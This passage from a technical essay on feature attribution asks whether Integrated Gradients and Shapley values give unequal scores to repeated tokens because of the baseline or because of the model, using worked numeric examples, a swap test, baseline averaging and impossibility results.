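The plain gradient uses no baseline, so a baseline can't have caused its bias toward the first token. Training a transformer on random labels doesn't make it symmetric, because it still has position information and may have learned accidental patterns from the training set. In that case, unequal scores would be correct. Kamp and colleagues try to isolate the attribution method's contribution to the bias by measuring how far each method's distribution over positions is from those of the other methods. They reason that a bias in the model alone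 would show up in all of them. But correct methods can disagree, as IG and the baseline Shapley value did on the minimum of two variables, and methods can agree because they share a baseline.

The study varies only the method, the model and the random seed, so it doesn't fill the gap left by the 2023 experiments. A bag-of-words classifier trained on the same sequences would help fill it. The output of such a classifier doesn't depend on word position, so if one position had the highest score more often than the others, the cause would have to be the method, its baseline or its rule for ties.

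*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) follows importance through the layers of language models, with the aim of isolating the positional bias inside the model. It uses layer conductance, a version of IG for inner layers. For the vector $h_s$ that a layer holds at position $s$, the score is

$$C(s) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{s,d}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{s,d}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

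where $F$ is the model's raw score for the next token. The second factor is the rate at which the vector changes as the input moves away from the baseline, and it takes the place of the displacement.

This factor makes it hard to separate the model's bias from the baseline's. In this example, the input to the three-token decoder from earlier, with its two layers of averaging, is the same word three times, and each token has an effect of 1. The first baseline in the table is zero everywhere, and the second keeps the first token, as programs often do with a start marker.

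| Baseline | Scores of the embeddings | Scores after the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0, 0.28, 0.11 | 0, 0.17, 0.22 |

The first layer's three vectors are equally important with the uniform baseline, but with the other baseline the third is more important than the second. The second and third tokens have the same baseline values in both rows, but the second and third vectors each include a share of the first token, which no longer changes. A reader who saw only the second row might conclude that the layer favours recent positions.

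### Early tokens in causal decoders

A uniform baseline is not enough to remove asymmetry in causal decoders either. IG with an all-zero baseline gave early tokens disproportionately large scores, which *Jacobian Scopes* traced to attention sinks. These are tokens, usually at the start of a text, that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning.

The example was a sentence in which LLaMA-3.2 1B predicts the word "liberal", mainly because of the earlier word "Columbia". About 1% of the way along the line from the zero baseline to the sentence, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first tokens, decaying roughly exponentially with position. Further along, they were often largest for function words such as "and". "Columbia" stood out only near the end of the line. A 20-step sum gives every point the same weight, so one point where the gradients are 100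 times as large as elsewhere would outweigh the other 19 together.

Multiplying the displacement by the gradient at the input alone is a useful comparison. With a zero baseline, this method, input × gradient, has the same displacement as IG, so the two differ only in where they take the gradient. *Jacobian Scopes* set the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The tasks were to predict the last word of a story passage and the last word of an English translation from German. More negative results are better:

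| Model | Story, IG | Story, input × gradient | Translation, IG | Translation, input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.87 | −1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.34 | −1.17 |

The path made IG much worse for two of the models and barely changed it for Qwen. For the larger Gemma model, IG was worse on stories and better on translations. The smaller Gemma model's result also depended on the test. When padding vectors replaced the removed tokens, its scores for the two methods on stories were almost the same (−0.81 and −0.80), while LLaMA's gap remained. Attention sinks are a plausible reason for the gaps, but the test doesn't examine positions, so it can't confirm that early tokens caused them.

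The baseline here is zero at every position, so it does not conflict with the symmetry axiom. The scores are unequal because the model treats the start of a text differently. But the model's behaviour near the baseline contributes heavily to these scores, and another uniform baseline might produce different ones. Part of the effect does not depend on any baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* used a gradient method without a baseline and also found raised scores for early tokens when LLaMA continued a random series of numbers. It again attributed them to attention sinks.

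A developer can compare several uniform baselines to see whether the scores at early positions persist. The start-of-text token is a poor baseline because it can act as an attention sink. *Jacobian Scopes* avoided both start and end markers for this reason when replacing tokens.

### The swap test

A developer can measure how much a position-dependent baseline contributes to the asymmetry by swapping two of its entries and rerunning IG with the same input and model. Any change in the scores then comes from the baseline.

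When two copies of a word are at symmetric positions, exchanging their baseline entries must exchange their scores. In the product example, replacing the baseline (0, 0.5) with (0.5, 0) changes the scores from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.75, so the gap changes from 0.5 to −0.5. The average of the two gaps is zero, so none of the original gap is due to the model.

When the model is not symmetric, part of the gap can remain. In the three-token decoder, let the baseline be (0.5, 0, 0). The first two copies of the word then score 0.306 and 0.278, a gap of 0.028. Exchanging the first two baseline entries changes the scores to 0.611 and 0.139, a gap of 0.472. The average gap is 0.25, which reflects the larger weight that the decoder gives to the first token. The original baseline almost hid this difference, so nearly equal scores don't prove that the model treats two positions alike.

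The average gap has this meaning because the decoder is linear. In a nonlinear model, exchanging the baseline entries also moves the path, which can change the gradients, so the part that remains is only a rough guide to the model's own asymmetry.

The test has some blind spots:

- Exchanging two entries of a uniform baseline does nothing, so the test can't detect problems such as attention sinks or a one-sided rule for ties.
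- A single input can mislead. For the minimum plus twice the maximum, the exchange changes nothing at the input (1, 1), but at (0.8, 0.8) the two unequal scores trade places.
- Random methods need the same random draws in both runs. Otherwise, the scores can change without any help from the baseline.
- If the baseline is padding with position vectors, the developer must decide what to exchange. Exchanging only the padding tokens changes nothing. Exchanging the complete vectors also moves the position vectors, which in the earlier linear example turned scores of 1 and 1 into 1.4 and 0.6.

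### Averaging over rearranged baselines

The swap test also suggests a repair, which is to average the scores over the rearranged baselines while keeping the input fixed:

$$\bar e(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} e(x;\ gb)$$

For the product, the scores from the baselines (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) average to 0.5 for each feature. The averages still satisfy completeness, because a symmetric model has the same output at every rearranged baseline. Here that output is 0, and the scores add up to 1.

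The average is equivariant for any invariant model to which the earlier result for rearranging the input and the baseline together applies. By that result, for any rearrangement $h$ in $G$,

$$\bar e(hx) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} e(hx;\ gb) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} h\,e(x;\ h^{-1}gb) = h\,\bar e(x)$$

The last step holds because, as $g$ runs through all the rearrangements, so does $h^{-1}g$.

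Averaging over every order of 128 tokens is infeasible, but comparing the copies of one word doesn't require it. If the word appears $k$ times, a developer only needs to rotate the $k$ baseline entries at those positions and average the scores over the $k$ rotations. Rotating identical words leaves the text unchanged, so rotating their averaged scores must leave those unchanged too, which means the scores are all equal. For two copies, this takes two runs of IG.

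Averaging the baselines first and running IG once takes less computation but gives different scores. The average of (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) is (0.25, 0.25), where the product is 0.0625. IG then gives each variable about 0.47. The scores are equal, but they total 0.94 instead of 1 because the output changes less from this baseline.

For a model that depends only on the sum of its token vectors, the two calculations agree. Rearranging the baseline doesn't change its sum, so the average gradient $G$ is the same every time, and the full average is simply

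$$\bar A_t = (e_t - \bar b) \cdot G$$

where $\bar b$ is the mean of the baseline vectors over all positions. A single run with this mean at every position gives the same scores. In the review with the baseline word worth 0.4 in fourth place, the mean is worth 0.08. Each "good" now scores 0.42, and the total is still 0.6. But "food", "and" and "service", which have no effect in the model, each score −0.08. They scored 0 before, because the unequal part of the baseline affected only one position, and the repair spreads it over all five.

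Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a different average, over explanations of rearranged inputs:

$$e_{\mathrm{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} e(gx)$$

Averaging an explanation over shifts of the input makes it invariant, which is right for some purposes. For instance, a list of the training examples that most influenced a prediction should stay the same when the input is shifted. In their tests on explanations that detect concepts in an input, invariance improved steadily as they averaged over more shifts and became perfect when they included them all. But averaging is wrong for attributions because it can hide which input contributed more. For the sum $x_1 + x_2$ with a baseline of zeros, IG gives 1 and 3 for the input (1, 3), and 3 and 1 for the swapped input. The average is 2 and 2.

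Putting each set of scores back in the original order before averaging avoids this. In an invariant model, the result is the same as averaging over rearranged baselines, because

$$g^{-1} e(gx;\ b) = e(x;\ g^{-1}b)$$

In a model that uses word order, the two procedures can give different scores. For the three-token decoder with baseline (0.5, 0, 0), averaging over all rearranged baselines gives 0.51, 0.23 and 0.09, which restores the ratio of 11 : 5 : 2 between the model's weights. These scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output at the rearranged baselines. Rearranging the three identical input tokens leaves the input unchanged, so the other procedure only averages the original scores over the positions and gives each token 0.23. This makes the scores equal even though the model gives the first token more weight. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore advise against enforcing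 invariance when the model is not invariant.

Rearranging the baseline can also make it useless as a comparison. Suppose the baseline for "good food and good service" is "good food and bad service". Exchanging its first and fourth words gives "bad food and good service", which is still a sensible comparison, but exchanging its fourth and fifth gives the ungrammatical "good food and service bad". Moving a start marker into the middle of a text makes even less sense. A developer can restrict the average to positions where the rearranged baselines remain meaningful, but the guarantee then covers only rearrangements of those positions.

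## Whether unequal scores are a fault

Averaging over rearranged baselines is a repair only if the unequal scores were wrong in the first place. For two copies of a word in a model that ignores order, the argument that they were wrong has three premises:

1. The model treats the two positions alike.
2. The input is the same at both positions.
3. An explanation should depend only on the model and the input.

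If all three hold, the copies should get equal scores. A developer can check the first two by examining the architecture and reading the text. The dispute is over the third, which is a view about what explanations are for.

### What an explanation may depend on

Crabbé and van der Schaar think of a symmetry as a transformation that leaves the information in the input unchanged. They reason that a faithful explanation of a model with that symmetry must respect it. An explanation that highlights one "good" more than the other shows a distinction that the model doesn't make. They assume the third premise in their notation, where an explanation is $e(x)$, a function of the input for a fixed model. The baseline is therefore part of the method and doesn't change when the input is rearranged.

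Sundararajan and colleagues also require matching baselines, so by their standard two copies of a word with different baselines don't play the "exact same role".

The third premise, taken strictly, is incompatible with completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau report that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model's output is always 1, no input affects it, so the dummy axiom requires every attribution to be zero. But with no baseline output to subtract, completeness requires the attributions to add up to 1.

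A weaker version of the premise avoids this problem. The baseline may affect the scores, but it may not introduce a difference between positions that is absent from both the model and the input. A uniform baseline satisfies this condition.

The case against even this weaker version starts from how people explain events. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a survey of the social sciences which found that they do so by contrast, saying why one thing happened rather than another. *The Explanation Game* concludes that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately rather than leave it as a detail of the method. On this view, the baseline is part of the question, and positions that differ from it by different amounts may deserve different shares.

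Outside machine learning, it is uncontroversial to give two equal quantities unequal credit for a change when they started from different values. Suppose two shops in a chain each sold 100 items this year, but last year one sold 20 and the other sold 90. Both shops' sales count equally toward the chain's total, but the first shop accounts for 80 of the increase and the second for 10.

Comparing each shop with its own past works because the two are connected. The fourth word of a review has no such connection with the baseline's fourth token, unless the user has a reason to pair them.

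Researchers disagree on whether IG answers a contrastive question. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) separates methods that explain a single prediction from methods that explain the transition between two inputs, and it puts IG in the first group, even though IG's formula contains both endpoints.

### A word that is expected in one place

Suppose a model rates how affectionate a letter is by adding up the effects of its words, ignoring word order and capitalization. Each "dear" adds 0.5, and the other words add nothing. One letter has "dear" as its first and tenth words. In the training data, nine in ten letters open with "dear", one in ten has it as the tenth word, and none has it anywhere else.

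If the baseline is the average at each position, its value is 0.45 at the first position and 0.05 at the tenth. IG then assigns 0.05 to the greeting and 0.45 to the later "dear".

These scores match a common intuition. Almost everyone opens a letter with "Dear", so the greeting reveals little about this writer's feelings. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) cites psychological research showing that judgments about what caused an outcome often depend on what is typical or normal, and builds this into a formal theory of causation. But the paper leaves open which considerations *should* affect such judgments. The research therefore can't show whether an explanation of a model should also depend on what is typical or normal.

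An average letter contains "dear" once and this one contains it twice. The two scores add up to 0.5, the value of the extra "dear", but nothing in the model marks the later copy as the extra one or justifies dividing that value unequally. Deleting either copy lowers the rating by 0.5. The scores of 0.05 and 0.45 reasonably describe what is unusual about the letter, but they would mislead a developer who wants to know which words the model responds to. That developer should use a uniform baseline.

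### A prompt that differs in one place

The counterfactual baseline "good food and bad service" gave the first "good" a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. These unequal scores are easier to defend. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) discusses the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition: to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the other. The first "good" appears in both reviews, so it can't explain why their ratings differ. Scores of 0.5 each would credit half of the difference to a word that didn't change, so the weaker premise gives the wrong answer to this question.

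A defender of equal scores can reply that "bad food and good service" would have been just as good a baseline. With this baseline, the first "good" scores 1 and the second scores 0. The model gives both edited reviews the same rating, so the difference between the two explanations can't come from the model.

When the baseline is the same text with one word changed, unequal scores are harmless as long as the reader knows which word the user edited. Someone who sees the scores without the baseline may take a score of 0 as evidence that the model ignored the word. The user also learns very little from the attribution. Only one position differs, so completeness requires its score to equal the whole change in output, which the user could have found by running the model on both texts.

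In the review, the user paired "good" with "bad" by editing one into the other. In the letter, the pairing depends on a convention about greetings that is not part of the model. Many position-dependent baselines have even less justification. When padding made the mean baseline smaller at the end of a text, "good" scored 0.49 there and 0.4 at the start. It is hard to think of a question that this difference answers, so even someone who accepts contrastive explanations should regard it as a fault.

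### Dropping symmetry on purpose

*Asymmetric Shapley values* rejects the symmetry axiom for a different reason. The ordinary Shapley value gives every order of adding the inputs the same weight. The asymmetric version lets the user choose a weight $w(\pi)$ for each order $\pi$, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(\text{inputs up to and including } i) - v(\text{inputs before } i)\big]$$

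These values still satisfy completeness, linearity and the Shapley version of dummy, but they satisfy symmetry for every game only if all orders have equal weight.

The purpose is to reflect causes in the data. In the paper, $v(S)$ is the average output over inputs that share the given values in $S$. Suppose a model adds two readings. The first is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second always copies it. For the input (1, 1), the average output is 1 before either reading is known and 2 once one of them is. Whichever reading comes first in the order gets 1 and the other gets 0. The ordinary Shapley value gives each 0.5, but if the first reading causes the second, a user might prefer to give the first 1 and the second 0.

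The paper applies this idea to a recurrent network that detects epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 readings. When only the chronological order was allowed, the scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 readings. The ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording.

Chronological order is a good choice for a system that makes predictions while the readings arrive, because each score then measures how much accuracy a reading adds beyond what the earlier readings provide. The paper checked this by training separate classifiers on the first $t$ readings for different values of $t$. Their accuracies closely matched the running total of the scores.

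For a finished sequence, left-to-right order is a much weaker reason for unequal scores. According to the paper, each recording is an arbitrary snapshot, so no part of it is systematically more predictive than another. The early readings score highly because they come first and later readings largely repeat their information. Adding the readings in reverse would probably have concentrated the scores in the last 25.

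Causal order is also doubtful in text. Two copies of "good" in a review probably both result from the writer's opinion, rather than one causing the other. If the user knows of no causal order, the paper's method reduces to the ordinary Shapley value. Even a known order doesn't determine how credit is divided, because the method puts causes first to find root causes and uses a version of the reverse order to test for discrimination.

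Later studies found further difficulties. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) gives examples where the method produces counter-intuitive results, but finds that it generally performs well and that using it with additive models avoids most of the problems. *cc-Shapley* (2026) reports inconsistent behaviour when a model predicts a cause from its effects and one effect acts through another. Review classifiers also predict a cause, the writer's opinion, from its effects, the words of the review.

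None of this justifies unequal scores that come from the baseline. If a uniform baseline replaces the conditional averages, each "good" scores 0.5 in a model that adds up its words, whatever the order. Order matters in the earlier logistic model with a baseline of zeros, where going from left to right gives the two copies 0.231 and 0.150 instead of 0.190 each. A position-dependent baseline creates a gap even in the additive model. Such a baseline is easier to overlook than a chosen order, because software such as *shapr* (2025) requires the user to specify the order.

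### Doubts about the axioms

The dispute so far rests on the assumption that axioms are a good guide to attribution. *Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by members of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends IG as a way to measure how strongly the units in one layer of a network affect those in another. It concedes that people disagree about which axioms are common sense, and that every path method satisfies the four most widely supported ones, including completeness.

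The post adds a fifth requirement that if someone rotates a layer's axes so that its activation vector lies along a single axis, that coordinate must get the whole attribution. The post sketches a proof that only the straight-line path meets all five requirements.

Symmetry isn't among the five, which makes sense for hidden layers, because whether two variables are symmetric depends on the choice of axes and a hidden layer often has no natural axes. For $x_1 + x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), each variable gets 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the input about (1.41, 0), and the first coordinate then gets the full 2. Word positions in a text aren't arbitrary in this way, so the omission doesn't count against symmetry for tokens.

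Apollo Research had no principled way to choose the baseline. The average activation isn't consistent from one layer to the next, though it seems like a natural choice. If a ReLU receives −1 and 1 equally often, its average input is 0 and its output at 0 is 0, but its average output is 0.5. Attributions computed from the average input therefore don't add up to the difference between the next layer's activation and its average.

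In the replies, one reader saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline and rejected completeness altogether. Someone answered, without much confidence, that completeness keeps attributions properly normalised, and that numbers without any such bound can hardly be called attributions.

Without completeness, the proof that unequal baselines force unequal scores in additive models no longer holds. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend that result to smooth, nearly linear models, where any method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and a continuity condition must return roughly the gradient times the displacement. But dropping completeness is not enough to make the scores equal, since occlusion doesn't satisfy it and still gave 1 and 0.5 for the sum with baseline (0, 0.5). The plain gradient at the input uses no baseline, so it gives equal scores to symmetric variables with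 equal values wherever it exists.

### Impossibility results

A more serious doubt is whether users can learn what they want to know from attributions, even when the scores are symmetric. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes near its actual value. It proves that for sufficiently rich classes of models, including ReLU networks of reasonable size, no test based on the scores of a complete and linear method is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The proof requires a baseline that allows for values outside the neighbourhood of the actual value.

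Two models can get the same attribution even if raising the input would increase one model's output and decrease the other's. For a model with one input, completeness fixes the attribution at $F(1) - F(0)$ for input 1 and baseline 0. The model $F(x) = x$ gets an attribution of 1, and raising the input further would raise its output. A second model could rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then fall with slope −1. Its output is also 1 at $x = 1$, so it gets the same attribution, but raising the input further would lower its output. Linearity extends the problem to models with several features.

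Complete methods are meant to divide up the change from the baseline, and scores read as a contrast with the baseline need not show the effect of small changes near the input. People still use them to judge that effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the study's measure of survival.

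A theorem about the worst case might also have little bearing on the models people train. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP, a popular Shapley method, were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. For IG, a baseline of zeros was generally worse than one with every feature at its minimum.

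Symmetry still has some value here. In a symmetric model, making the same change to either copy of a word has the same effect on the output. Equal scores correctly show that the two effects are equal, even if they are a poor guide to the size or direction of the effect, while unequal scores suggest a difference that doesn't exist. However, a user who knows that the model is symmetric doesn't need an attribution to learn that the effects are equal.

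Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. In their example with ten features, detecting sensitivity with over 90% reliability and no false alarms takes roughly 20,000 model evaluations. Comparing two copies of a word takes only two evaluations. A developer can replace each copy in turn with the same substitute and compare the outputs, which will be equal if the model ignores order.

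Some of these results hold even without completeness. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. Gradients are not informative in this sense when the model could be any differentiable function, but they are if the user also knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small.

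Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose properties of the model, such as its robustness or simplicity, along with the explanation. A statement that the model ignores word order would be a disclosure of the same kind, although they prove nothing about symmetry. If the developer also published the baseline, a reader who saw a score of 0.5 for one "good" and 0.1 for the other could work out that the difference did not come from the model.
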